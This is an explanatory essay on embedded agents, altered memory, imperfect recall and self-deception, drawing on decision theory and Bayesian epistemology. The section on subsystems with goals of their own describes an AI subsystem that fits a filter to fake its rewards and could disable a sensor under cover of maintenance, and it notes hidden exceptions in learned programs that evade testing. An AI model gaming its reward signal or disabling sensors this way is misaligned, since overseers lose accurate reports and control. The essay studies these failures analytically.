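Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average reward as $1/|A|$, and Hibbard repeats their figure. But in the environment they describe, $1/|A|$ is the chance of getting *no* reward, so the average should be $1 - 1/|A|$. The two figures agree only if there are exactly two actions. With ten actions, the random agent would average 0.9, not 0.1. The theorem still holds because the deterministic agent still gets no reward, and with more than two actions the gap between the agents is wider than Orseau and Ring claimed.

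Hibbard compares the result to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. A player who can predict the other always wins, while a player who chooses at random wins half the time. In his software experiments, each player learned the other's habits using a table that grew when the player won and shrank when it lost. One player usually ended up with all the memory and the other could never recover, unless the players made random choices often enough.

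Orseau and Ring's environment can make the agent repeat itself just by restoring the same memory, without learning the agent's habits. An agent with an intact memory would not need randomness here, because it could take one action at step 2 and a different one at every later step, and get the full reward from step 3 onwards. Randomness partly substitutes for memory, but a random agent cannot recompute what it would have done, so it loses the action check. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could verify its record.

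### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists had already studied a person who cannot tell whether he has been in the same situation before. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to him), the second leads home (worth 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (worth 1). He knows that when he reaches an intersection, he won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has passed another. He is not allowed to make notes.

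If he plans to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans to continue, he gets 1. No fixed plan can get him home, because he would have to do different things at two intersections that look the same to him. But he can decide to continue with probability $p$ at each intersection. His expected payoff is then

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that random choices of this kind can beat every fixed plan only if a person may pass through two indistinguishable situations on the same path. Whenever such a path exists, some payoffs make randomising strictly better, such as those that reward only a route requiring different actions in the two situations. The environment in Orseau and Ring's proof relies on the same weakness of fixed plans, which must take the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart.

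The example is best known for a puzzle about belief. Suppose the driver plans to continue at every intersection. When he reaches one, he thinks there is a one-half probability that it is the first. Exiting now seems to be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, more than the 1 he expects from his plan. He now wants to exit, although he always knew he would reach an intersection and his preferences haven't changed.

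The random plan has a similar problem. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so he assigns a probability of 0.6 to being at the first. If he then reconsiders, assuming that any new rule will apply at both intersections, he will want to continue with probability only 1/3.

He can estimate where he is in more than one way. The figure of 0.6 comes from counting how often he would visit each intersection if he made the trip many times, a method that *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls "Generalized Thirding". He could instead divide the probability of each complete journey equally among the intersections it passes through, which gives 2/3.

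Piccione and Rubinstein show that a person can lose money by dividing each journey's probability among the situations along it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether he will face one situation or two that look just like it. With this method, he always gives a probability of one half to being on the branch with one situation, so he will accept a bet that pays him $1.10 if he is on that branch and costs him $1 if he isn't. On the other branch, he accepts the bet twice and loses $2, so on average he loses 45 cents. Piccione and Rubinstein still have no firm view about which method is right.

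The driver can resolve the puzzle by treating only his present choice as open and assuming that he will follow the original plan at any other intersection. If the probability that he is at the first intersection is 0.6, exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a reply to Piccione and Rubinstein, concludes that planning in the bar and choosing on the road involve different considerations but do not conflict. Piccione and Rubinstein find this reasoning appealing but do not think it is always valid. The dispute is partly about what the driver controls, and a better account of his memory would not settle it.

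Larger problems of this kind are also hard to solve. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. They generated 61 test problems, including some in which developers test an AI agent in simulation and need it to forget whether it has been in one before. A commercial program designed to find the best strategy failed on all but tiny problems. They therefore look for strategies that the agent could not improve by changing only one choice, a standard that the driver's original plan meets.

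### An agent that expects tampering

An agent that knows its memory may be altered is worse off than the driver, who knows the map and the payoffs and is unsure only which intersection he has reached. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, how many time steps have passed or what it did in them.

Orseau and Ring find that an agent whose memory can be altered faces a regress. To choose an action, it has to work out what it will do once it has a new memory. But its future self will not know what came before, so to interpret that memory it will have to consider every earlier memory that might have led to it, and what it would have done in each case. Those choices depended in turn on what the agent expected to do later. AIXI avoids the regress because it knows its past.

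They stop the regress by giving up on working out what the agent actually did. Every possible sequence of actions counts equally. The probability of finding oneself with memory $m$ is then

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_t \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{\text{number of sequences } a_{1:t} \text{ after which } q \text{ writes } m}{|A|^t}$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $\gamma_t$ is a weight for step $t$, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of those step weights. One can think of the formula as drawing an environment at random, with simpler ones more likely, then drawing a step, and then choosing the actions by coin tosses. The formula gives the probability that the chosen environment writes $m$ at the chosen step. The weights $\gamma_t$ have to favour early steps because probability can't be spread evenly over infinitely many steps. To judge which world it is in, the agent can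 compare how much each environment contributes to the total.

Orseau and Ring apply this to three simple environments, for an agent with two possible actions. The *copycat* environment records the actions the agent has taken. The *static* environment writes the same string at every step, whatever the agent does. The *print-ones* environment adds a 1 at each step. The table shows roughly how much each contributes, leaving out $\Gamma$, if the agent finds a random string of $L$ bits or a string of $L$ ones in its memory.

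| Environment | Random string of length $L$ | String of $L$ ones |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | $w_c\,2^{-L}\,\gamma_L$ | $w_c\,2^{-L}\,\gamma_L$ |
| Static | $2^{-L}$ | $2^{-K(L)}$ |
| Print-ones | 0 | $w_p\,\gamma_L$ |

$K(L)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $L$, and $w_c$ and $w_p$ are the prior weights of the copycat and print-ones environments.

Suppose the agent finds a random string of 20 bits, and the step weights halve at each step. The copycat then contributes less than a millionth as much as the static environment. The agent will conclude that its memory is a fixed string unrelated to its past, even if the string is a perfect record of its actions. The gap is much smaller if the weight of step $t$ is $2^{-K(t)}$, because 20 is a simple number and step 20 then loses little weight. The agent's beliefs about its past therefore depend heavily on a choice of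 weights that it has no evidence about.

Treating every sequence of actions as equally likely also ignores what the agent knows about its own policy. Suppose the policy is to always take action 1. After twenty steps in the copycat environment, the agent's memory would certainly be a string of twenty ones. The formula gives this string a probability of about one in a million at that step, because it averages over action sequences the agent would never take. For the same reason, the formula makes no use of the action check. Orseau and Ring accept that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities, and suggest that this may be the deepest insight of their work.

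The agent would be even worse off if the environment could rewrite its program as well as its memory. It could no longer check its memory by asking whether it would have taken the recorded actions, since its earlier self might have followed a different policy. In a companion paper, Orseau and Ring go further and treat the agent as nothing but bits on the environment's tape. To Wyeth and Hutter, this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Hibbard objects that it gives no way to calculate the probabilities it relies on.

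### Memory outside the environment

Alexander proves, in *Private memory confers no advantage*, that an agent that already remembers all its percepts and actions would not benefit from the natural precaution of keeping some memory where nothing else can reach it.

He imagines an agent with scratch paper that the environment cannot see. If the agent decides what to write by a fixed rule, it doesn't need the paper, because it can work out from its history what it would have written. The harder case is an agent that writes something random, such as the result of a coin toss, and acts on it later. Alexander constructs a second agent that has no paper and chooses its next action with probability

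$$\pi'(a \mid h) = \frac{P^{\pi}(ha)}{P^{\pi}(h)}$$

where $P^{\pi}(h)$ is the probability that the original agent would take the actions in history $h$, given the percepts in it. In any environment, the two agents have the same probability of producing any given history, so they also have the same expected reward.

Suppose an agent tosses a coin and writes the result on paper. After heads it always pulls the lever, and after tails it picks between the lever and the button at random at each step. Its chance of pulling the lever at the first step is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and its chance of pulling it at both of the first two steps is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. An agent without paper can imitate it by pulling the lever with probability 0.75 at the first step and, if it did so, pulling it again with probability 5/6 at the second, since 0.75 × 5/6 = 0.625.

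Alexander notes that the imitation may take far more computation than the original, that private notes can make an agent easier to build, and that the proof does not cover environments that can simulate the agent. The proof also assumes that the agent has a perfect record of its history, which makes private memory redundant. Private memory can be very valuable to an agent without such a record. In Orseau and Ring's environment, a single private mark would let a deterministic agent earn the full reward, because it could record that step 2 was over and then do something else. A driver who could make such a mark at the first intersection would get home every time and receive 4 instead of 4/3. Alexander does not consider agents whose history may be counterfeit, though he notes that the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, belongs to the environment and that the outside world can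 observe or modify it.

Hibbard thinks a realistic agent might have a small amount of secure memory and a larger amount that is vulnerable. It could store keys for message authentication codes in the secure part. These codes are short tags calculated from a text and a secret key. Anyone who changes the text without knowing the key cannot produce the right tag, so the agent could detect a forged record but not recover the original. An environment might still restore an older record with its genuine tag, unless the secure memory also held a count of the steps. An agent with such a memory would have a reason to protect it, whatever its goals.

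### False memories without self-deception

The agent at the lever is deluded about its past. It falsely believes that the third pull failed, and the belief persists because the environment erased the contrary evidence after the agent had received it. The prediction-seeking agent is deluded in the same way at every step after the first switch, even though it has a clock. Its record is always counterfeit, and it never has two versions at once to compare.

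Altered or missing memories do not always produce false beliefs. The deterministic agent in the proof about random policies loses all its reward because it cannot tell one step from another, and would do so even if it had no beliefs about the past. The absent-minded driver knows exactly what he will forget and has correct beliefs about how often he will be at each intersection. An agent that expects tampering may give a false hypothesis a high probability, but its prior alone could be the cause.

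None of these agents has deceived itself, because none brings about its false belief for a purpose. Either something else alters the agent's memory or the agent is forgetful from the start. A false memory might suit the agent's goals, but only by chance. The closest case is the environment that deletes every unrewarded pull from the agent's memory. This would be self-deception if the agent had arranged the deletions in order to believe that the lever always gives a reward.

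## Can an agent deceive itself by forgetting or by being divided into parts?

It is hard to see how a deceiver and a victim could share one set of beliefs and a full memory of the plan. Philosophers who think that people deceive themselves on purpose therefore usually propose either that the deceiver forgets the plan before it takes effect or that the deceiver and victim are different parts of one mind. AIXI cannot use either method, because it has perfect memory and a single set of probabilities. An embedded agent might use both, because it may be able to alter its own memory and its parts can work against one another.

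### Planned forgetting

In Salow's example of planned forgetting, a woman asks a friend for a compliment, forgets that she asked, and a year later hears the compliment and takes it to be honest. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.6 that she is popular and thinks her friend is as reliable as the frank friend in the earlier example. The compliment raises her probability to 0.93, although the friend would have given it whether or not she was popular.

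In Brian McLaughlin's example, someone who wants to miss an unpleasant meeting writes the wrong date in her appointment book, expecting to believe the entry when she reads it later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more elaborate case, in which an official destroys the records of her illegal activities and creates false diary entries and emails, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. When investigators question her a year later, she relies on the false evidence and sincerely believes that she was not involved. The case avoids both paradoxes of self-deception because she never holds contradictory beliefs at the same time and doesn't have to keep her plan in mind for it to work.

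Some plans to deceive oneself work even if the person remembers them. An atheist may decide that belief in God is the best bet, practise a religion until he believes, and then conclude that God's grace led him to the truth by a misguided route. His belief changes partly because people tend to believe what they practise, whatever the evidence, so his method relies on faulty updating rather than forgetting.

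One objection to explaining self-deception by forgetting is that people often seem to deceive themselves immediately. A philosopher can persuade herself that her article is excellent while she is reading a rejection letter full of accurate criticisms. Drawn-out schemes to deceive oneself also tend to lack the inner tension that people associate with self-deception. These are good reasons to doubt that planned forgetting explains most human cases, but weaker reasons to doubt that an artificial agent could deceive itself this way, since a machine might be able to erase a memory at once.

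The theorem about expected posteriors assumes that the agent's memory stays intact, and planned forgetting violates that assumption. Whether an agent can raise its own confidence *on average* by forgetting on purpose depends on what its later self knows about the forgetting.

### What the later self knows about its memory

The economists Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), give a formula for what a forgetful person should believe. Suppose someone hears nothing with probability $q$, which counts as good news about her ability, and otherwise gets bad news. She later remembers bad news with probability $\lambda$. She cannot invent memories, so any bad news she recalls was real. If she recalls none, the probability that the news was good is

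$$r = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-\lambda)}$$

The denominator is the total probability that she remembers no bad news, either because the news was good or because it was bad and she forgot it.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to receive good or bad news and forgets bad news with probability 0.8. It recalls no bad news with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it knows how often it forgets, it then assigns a probability of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, to the news having been good. In the remaining tenth of cases, it recalls bad news and assigns a probability of 0. Its average probability of good news is 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5, the same as its prior.

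A later self that believes it never forgets treats having no memory of bad news as proof that the news was good. In nine cases out of ten it gives good news a probability of 1, so the average probability rises to 0.9. Bénabou and Tirole also allow for people who are partly aware that they forget, as in the middle row of the table.

| How much bad news the later self thinks it forgets | Probability of good news if it recalls nothing bad | Average over all cases |
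|---|---|---|
| 80%, which is correct | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.90 |

To raise its average confidence in this way, an agent therefore needs both to forget and to be wrong about how much it forgets. An agent that remembered everything but thought it forgot 80% of bad news would doubt good news that was real, and its average confidence would fall to 0.28.

Forgetting can still deceive an agent on a particular occasion, even if the agent knows its habits perfectly. Suppose the woman with the appointment book falsifies one entry in fifty and knows this, but has forgotten which one. She should give each entry a 0.98 probability of being true. When she reads the false one, she is 98% confident of a wrong date, so her plan has almost certainly worked. But she also has a 2% doubt about each of the 49 true entries. Those doubts add up to 0.98, which exactly balances her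 error about the false one. If she falsified half the entries, she would give each one a probability of only 0.5.

The same applies to the woman who arranges a compliment. If she knows that she always makes such requests, she should treat her friend as a yes-man and stay at 0.6. If she rarely makes them, a compliment she requested can mislead her, but she will also have to discount honest compliments a little.

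### A model of selective memory

A rational agent normally wouldn't want to mislead its later self, but Bénabou and Tirole think a person might, because confidence can make up for weak willpower. In their model, an earlier self receives news about her ability and can influence whether she will remember it. A later self then learns how much effort a task will take and decides whether to attempt it. If she succeeds, the reward comes later still. The later self gives too much weight to the immediate effort by multiplying the future reward by a number $\beta$ below 1. The earlier self, who is planning further ahead, wouldn't do this.

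In an invented example, success is worth 1, and its chance is 0.8 after good news and 0.4 after bad. The two kinds of news are equally likely. The effort required, measured in the same units as success, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.75. After bad news, the earlier self wants the later one to attempt the task whenever the effort is below 0.4. A later self who remembers the bad news will attempt it only if the effort is below 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. Forgetting might help if the effort is between 0.3 and 0.4. However, it might also make the later self so confident that she attempts the task when the effort is above 0.4, which even the earlier self would not want.

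The later self knows that her earlier self had this incentive to forget. An equilibrium therefore consists of a rate of recall that is best for the earlier self, given how much the later self will trust her memory, and a level of trust that is correct given that rate. With these numbers there are three equilibria.

| Share of bad news she recalls | Chance of success she expects if she recalls nothing bad | She then attempts the task at costs below | Average payoff |
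|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.188 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.169 |

If the later self expects complete honesty, she trusts the absence of bad news. Hiding bad news would then lead her to attempt the task at any cost up to 0.6, which is far too high, so the earlier self is honest. If the later self expects all bad news to be hidden, its absence reassures her only a little. Hiding it then does some good and little harm, so the earlier self hides it. In the middle equilibrium, the benefit and harm of hiding bad news are equal, so the earlier self has no reason to change her rate of recall.

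The person's expectations about her own memory help determine whether she is honest with herself. Bénabou and Tirole prove that when forgetting costs nothing, people with strong enough willpower always remember bad news and people with weak enough willpower always forget it. In the example, honesty is the only equilibrium if $\beta$ is above 0.8, and forgetting everything is the only one if $\beta$ is below 2/3. Between these values there are three equilibria, so two people with identical willpower may treat bad news in opposite ways. The amount of forgetting must also jump somewhere in this range, so a small difference in willpower can produce a large difference in memory.

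The average payoffs in the table show that the person can be worse off for deceiving herself. When she recalls none of her bad news, she has the same information as if she had received no news. She never fully believes good news, even when it is true, so she gives up on tasks that are worth attempting. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a ruler whose entourage is afraid to bring him bad news. She would have been better off committing to honesty in advance. They quote Charles Darwin, who noted every fact that went against his results, "without fail and at once", because he had found that such facts escaped his memory more easily than favourable ones.

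In their model, self-deception is always harmful if every cost of effort is equally likely, as in the example. It can help if high costs are rare enough, because the later self's doubts about good news then seldom stop her from attempting a worthwhile task. It is more likely to help people with weaker willpower.

The person can deceive herself without being able to delete a memory at will. She can dwell on praise, avoid reminders of failure, or look for reasons to think that a critic has poor judgement. But she must lose track of why she did these things, because remembering the effort to forget would reveal that there was something to forget. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that a person may remember drinking a lot of wine one evening without remembering how much she simply felt like drinking. Her memory of the wine is then weak evidence that she was trying to forget something.

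The model predicts that most people can overrate themselves even though everyone uses Bayes' rule. Suppose 30% of people have high ability, the rest receive bad news, and those with bad news forget it 90% of the time. Then 63% overrate themselves, 30% underrate themselves, and 7% correctly recognise that their ability is low. With the earlier success rates, the true average is 0.52 and everyone who recalls no bad news expects 0.529, so 93% of people think they are better than average. The overestimates are more common than the underestimates but smaller, and the two cancel exactly.

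Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey in which 94% of college professors said they were better than their average colleague. This is weak evidence for their model, and they warn that such answers may reflect how people want to appear. Experiments showing that people remember successes better than failures give the model some support, although it was built to accommodate this pattern.

A more distinctive prediction is that the earlier self should want to forget *good* news when high ability makes effort less necessary, as in an examination that a student only has to pass, because confidence would tempt the later self to work less. Students who dismiss their past grades as luck seem to be doing this. If people valued confidence only because it felt good, they would have no such reason to play down their successes. Bénabou and Tirole propose comparing the two kinds of task to find out which motive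 people have.

If $\beta$ is 1, the earlier and later selves agree about which efforts are worth making, and hiding news can only lead to mistakes. AIXI, as defined by the earlier formula, adds up rewards until a fixed final step without favouring the present, so it would lack this motive for forgetting even if it could forget. The application to AIXI is an inference, because Bénabou and Tirole discuss only people.

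### Should an agent trust a self that will have forgotten?

An agent that plans to forget expects its later self to have a belief that it does not now share. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule, the *principle of reflection*, that seems to forbid this:

$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(H \mid P_{\text{later}}(H) = r\bigr) = r$$

The agent's current probability for $H$, conditional on its later giving $H$ probability $r$, should be $r$. Averaging over the possible values of $r$ gives the earlier theorem's result that the expected later probability equals the present one.

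Van Fraassen defended the reflection principle with a betting argument. An agent that violates the principle is vulnerable to a diachronic Dutch book. Rescorla (2016) explains in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that this is a series of bets, offered at different times, each of which the agent finds acceptable but which together guarantee a loss.

The argument looks doubtful when an agent can forget. Suppose a woman ate spaghetti tonight. She is certain of this now, but in a year she will have forgotten and will give it a probability of 0.1, because she eats spaghetti about one night in ten. Tonight a bookmaker could sell her a $1 ticket that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti tonight, then buy it back in a year for 10 cents, so she is certain to lose 90 cents. Yet it would be absurd for her to doubt now that she ate spaghetti just because she will later forget it.

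According to Rescorla, some philosophers conclude from the implausibility of reflection that something is wrong with diachronic Dutch book arguments in general. That conclusion would undermine a prominent defence of updating by Bayes' rule, which relies on a similar argument. Others look for a difference between the two cases that would let the argument support Bayesian updating but not reflection.

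Frank Arntzenius devised a stranger case in 2003, which *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* retells. The law admits travellers to Shangri-La only if, once inside, they no longer know which path they took. A fair coin decides whether you go by the mountains or by the sea. The guardians will leave your memory alone if you go by the mountains, but if you go by the sea, they will replace your memories of it with false memories of the mountains when you arrive.

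Suppose you go by the mountains. On the way, you are certain of your path, since you can see it. When you arrive, you have vivid memories of the mountains, but you would have had the same memories if you had come by the sea. Arntzenius concludes that your probability of having come by the mountains should fall to one half, even though you have forgotten nothing. If the guardians' method failed one time in ten, it should fall to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53. But Bayes' rule, applied step by step, would leave you certain, because nothing that happened at the gate was evidence that you hadn't come by the mountains. Which answer is right depends on whether your beliefs should be based only on the evidence you have now or also on the evidence you had before.

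The agent in Orseau and Ring's model of altered memory treats its record as true, so it would be certain that it had travelled by the mountains. It would be right after a journey by the mountains but wrong after one by the sea. Over many journeys, its average probability for the mountains would be 1, although the coin toss would send it that way only half the time. This is the same mistake made by the later self that thinks it never forgets.

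Whether an agent should defer to its later self also depends on when it asks. Before the coin lands, a traveller has no reason to disagree with the probability of one half that she will assign inside Shangri-La. Once she sees the mountains, she knows something her later self won't be able to rely on, so she shouldn't defer to that self. Before any news arrives, the forgetful agent can likewise accept that good news has a probability of 0.56 in the cases where it later recalls nothing bad. After it receives bad news, it knows that its later self may be misled. An agent that understands its forgetting can therefore satisfy reflection before it learns anything and violate it afterwards. If its later self will wrongly believe that it never forgets, the earlier self should disagree with it from the start, because good news will have arrived in only 56% of the cases where the later self assigns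 it a probability of 1.

### Davidson's divided mind

Forgetting cannot explain how the philosopher deceives herself while reading her rejection letter. Davidson explains this by saying that her mind is divided at the time, which on his view requires only a boundary between conflicting attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes his view from the stronger views of Amélie Rorty, who allows the deceiving part to be a relatively independent agent with its own beliefs, desires and intentions, and David Pears, who also treats it as a separate centre of agency.

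Such a boundary makes contradictory beliefs easier to understand. A person can believe a claim and also believe its negation without ever combining the two into belief in a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some who accept this in general may still doubt that it can happen when the contradiction is obvious. Davidson also requires the unwelcome belief to have an effect, so the Nazi official's recognition of his guilt must keep influencing him without entering his conscious view of himself.

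The main objection is that dividing the mind only relocates the deceiver. The deceiving part must know the truth, notice when the other part is about to discover it, and choose a way to prevent this. If it can do all that, it is a second agent, and this is ordinary deception between two agents in one body. If it can't, it is unclear how it could deceive the other part. Davidson's modest division avoids positing a second agent but doesn't explain why the boundary lies exactly where the person needs it.

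Even philosophers who think self-deception is intentional generally agree that explanations of it should divide the mind only in ways also needed to explain other behaviour. Some psychologists have reported that people can pursue goals flexibly without being aware of them, which would make a hidden plan to deceive oneself less mysterious. Other writers doubt that these findings apply to self-deception.

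The objection is less serious for artificial agents, because engineers can build the division and describe it exactly. Suppose one part of an agent collects evidence and another forms beliefs from it. If the collecting part suppresses 80% of bad news, the calculation is the same as for forgetting. If the believing part accounts for the suppression, it assigns good news a probability of 0.56 when it receives no bad news, and the average stays at 0.5. If it assumes the collecting part reports everything, the average rises to 0.9. Bénabou and Tirole consider selves at different times, so applying their formula to simultaneous parts is an inference. If it does apply, division has the same limit as forgetting, and one part can shift another's beliefs on average only if the other part misunderstands it.

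### Subsystems with goals of their own

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant describe a deliberately simple agent with two subsystems. An *epistemic* subsystem aims for accurate beliefs. An *instrumental* subsystem chooses actions and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, it may find it easier to fool the epistemic subsystem than to improve the world.

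Suppose the epistemic subsystem starts with the original weights for Coin and Steady, so it expects a reward of 0.6 from the lever and 0.7 from the button. The instrumental subsystem, which is judged by the reward that the epistemic subsystem estimates, installs a filter that makes every pull of the lever look rewarded. After three pulls, the epistemic subsystem expects 0.83 from the lever, and further pulls bring this closer to 1. The instrumental subsystem now has a better score than it could have got from the button, regardless of the lever's actual rewards.

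Conflict can also start with the epistemic subsystem. Demski and Garrabrant say only that bad outcomes could follow if it became too strong, but one can see how. A subsystem that cares only about accuracy would want to run even dangerous experiments, such as having a self-driving car hit pedestrians to learn how badly they are injured at a given speed. It could also report a slightly false belief to get the instrumental subsystem to give it more control, then use that control to make the world easier to predict, so that the later gain in accuracy outweighs the initial error.

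Demski and Garrabrant themselves call it unrealistic to treat the two subsystems as separate agents with their own goals. A commenter on their post objected that subsystems need not have long-term goals. A subsystem might pursue a limited task for a limited time, choose from a small set of actions, or use only familiar methods. For example, someone writing an essay can concentrate on making it good without constantly thinking about her wider aims or trying every possible way to improve it.

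The same commenter thought the design had a more basic flaw: the epistemic subsystem cannot observe the agent's actions. If it could, it would detect that the instrumental subsystem had fitted a filter. Coin and Steady both predict that a filtered lever will appear to pay, so the readings would no longer be evidence for either. The epistemic subsystem would still expect 0.6 from the lever, and the instrumental subsystem would do better to press the button.

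This is a strong objection to the simple design, but a subsystem benefits from seeing an action only if it understands the action's effects. A more capable instrumental subsystem might choose an action that looks like routine maintenance but disables a sensor. Demski and Garrabrant therefore want designs that do not depend on the subsystems being about equally powerful. Their example is generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks learn by competing. Training can fail if one becomes too strong, because the other then has nothing useful to learn from.

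They also explain why an agent might have conflicting parts. A large task often has to be divided into smaller ones. An agent that builds houses may need a subsystem for stairs, but that subsystem shouldn't sacrifice the rest of the house to build better stairs. It is also hard to make a subsystem do its job rather than convince the rest of the agent that it is doing it, since the rest of the agent can reward only what it can observe. Engineers might avoid both problems in subsystems they design themselves.

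The problem is harder when an agent finds its subsystems by searching through many possible programs and keeping those that perform well. Some of these programs may pursue goals of their own that happened to produce good results during the search. The MIRI post compares them to intelligent animals, which evolved through selection for reproduction but want many other things.

Testing such a program may not reveal the difference. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that should print only 1s and would cause a disaster if it ever printed a 0. Among programs of a given length, the longest delay before a first 0 grows faster than any computable function of that length, so no practical period of observation could make the agent certain that an arbitrary program was safe. Short programs deserve somewhat more trust, because they have less room for a hidden exception. The agent could do much better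 if it could inspect and understand the program, but programs produced by machine learning are often difficult to analyse.

When one subsystem fools another, the resulting belief may be false and may persist despite evidence that the agent could have used. Whether the agent has deceived *itself* depends on whose goal the belief serves. The rejected philosopher's desire for her article to be good belongs to her as a whole person, however her mind is divided. The instrumental subsystem at the lever pursues a high score, while the agent as a whole was supposed to collect rewards and may now be collecting fewer. This subsystem is more like a stranger who fits a filter to the agent's sensors, although it is inside the agent and the agent may have created it.

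## What happens when an agent cannot tell what its own evidence is?

An agent could remember everything, have no conflicting parts and apply Bayes' rule without error, yet still be unsure what it has learned. Suppose a woman glances at a wall that looks red. If the wall is red and the light is normal, she has arguably learned its colour. If the wall is white and lit by a red lamp, she hasn't, but it looks the same to her. The proof that an inquiry cannot be expected to favour one side does not cover such cases, because the agent in the proof always knows which result it has received.

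### Evidence functions

An *evidence function* $E$ describes what an agent would learn from an inquiry in each world it might be in. Let $W$ be the set of worlds that the agent cannot yet rule out. For each world $w$ in $W$, $E(w)$ is the set of worlds that the agent's new evidence would leave open if $w$ were actual. The smaller this set, the more the agent learns. For every $w$, a useless inquiry has $E(w) = W$, and one that settles every question has $E(w) = \{w\}$.

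Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, relates biased inquiry to three properties that such a function may have:

| In plain words | In symbols | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's evidence is true | $w \in E(w)$ | Factivity |
| If the agent has some evidence, it can tell that it has it | If $v \in E(w)$, then $E(v) \subseteq E(w)$ | Positive introspection |
| If the agent lacks some evidence, it can tell that it lacks it | If $v \in E(w)$, then $E(w) \subseteq E(v)$ | Negative introspection |

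The two introspection properties compare the actual world $w$ with a world $v$ that the agent cannot rule out. Positive introspection requires that the agent would have learned at least as much in $v$ as it has in $w$. Negative introspection requires that it would have learned no more. If both hold, the agent has the same evidence in every world it cannot rule out. If its evidence is also true, $E$ sorts the worlds into separate cells, and the agent learns only which cell it is in.

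Asking the flattering friend is an inquiry of this kind. The worlds differ in whether the agent's colleagues like it and in whether the friend says they do. The agent learns which answer it got, so one cell contains the worlds where the friend says "they do" and the other contains the rest.

One step in the earlier proof requires the possible results to be separate cells. The expected posterior is a sum in which each result $e$ contributes the probability of *receiving* $e$ times $P(H \mid e)$, and the denominator of $P(H \mid e)$ in Bayes' rule is the probability that $e$ is *true*. These two probabilities are equal and cancel if the results are separate cells. They don't cancel if the results overlap, because $e$ can then be true in worlds where the agent receives some other result.

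Das argues that factivity and negative introspection cannot both hold if the senses ever provide conclusive evidence about the outside world. Our senses sometimes mislead us without warning. If the woman's evidence is always true, it can't include "the wall is red" when the wall is white. But nothing alerts her to the red lamp, so she can't tell that she lacks this evidence. Negative introspection also fails in some formal models of knowledge where positive introspection holds. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) proves this for agents in games who may be uninformed about one another's strategies.

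### Das's wall

In Das's main example, which combines sight and smell, a person is about to enter a room and examine a wall. She is 99% confident that the wall is red and made of sandalwood. She assigns a 0.5% chance to it being white sandalwood under a red lamp, and a 0.5% chance to it being red but made of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. She has already ruled out the wall being both white and made of ordinary wood.

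Whichever wall she finds, it will look red and smell of sandalwood. Suppose each sense gives her conclusive evidence when it works properly and none when something fools it, and she can't tell which is happening. If the wall is white, she learns from its smell that it is sandalwood, which rules out the perfumed wall, but learns nothing about its colour. If the wall is perfumed, she learns from its look that it is red, which rules out the white wall, but learns nothing about the wood.

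| Actual wall | Prior | Walls her evidence leaves open | Posterior for "red and sandalwood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sandalwood | 0.990 | Red sandalwood | 1 |
| White sandalwood, red lamp | 0.005 | Red sandalwood, white sandalwood | 0.995 |
| Red ordinary wood, perfume | 0.005 | Red sandalwood, red ordinary wood | 0.995 |

Both figures of 0.995 are 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.005). Her confidence rises in every case, including the two in which she is wrong. Her prior was 0.99, but her expected posterior is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.995, or 0.99995.

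The evidence "it is sandalwood" has a 0.995 probability of being true, but only a 0.005 probability of being all she learns. When the wall is white, she can rule out one way of being wrong, and she doesn't notice that her eyes have given her no information. If she noticed, she would conclude that the wall was white, which would offset the gains elsewhere.

The shift is tiny here because she was nearly certain already. Salow describes a version you could use to fish for compliments. A friend knows whether you are popular. If you are, the friend arranges a red wall and a real bird call. If you aren't, the friend tosses a coin to decide which of them to replace with an illusion, either a white wall under red light or a bird flute. With a prior of 0.6 that you are popular, your posterior would be 1 if you are and 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 if you aren't, for an average of 0.9.

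More senses would make the scheme more effective. If you had ten independent senses and the friend fooled one at random whenever you were unpopular, the lowest posterior would be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With a hundred senses, it would be about 0.993. Results like this lead Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, to describe such agents as capable of deliberate self-delusion, because they can raise their confidence in a claim as high as they like whether or not it is true.

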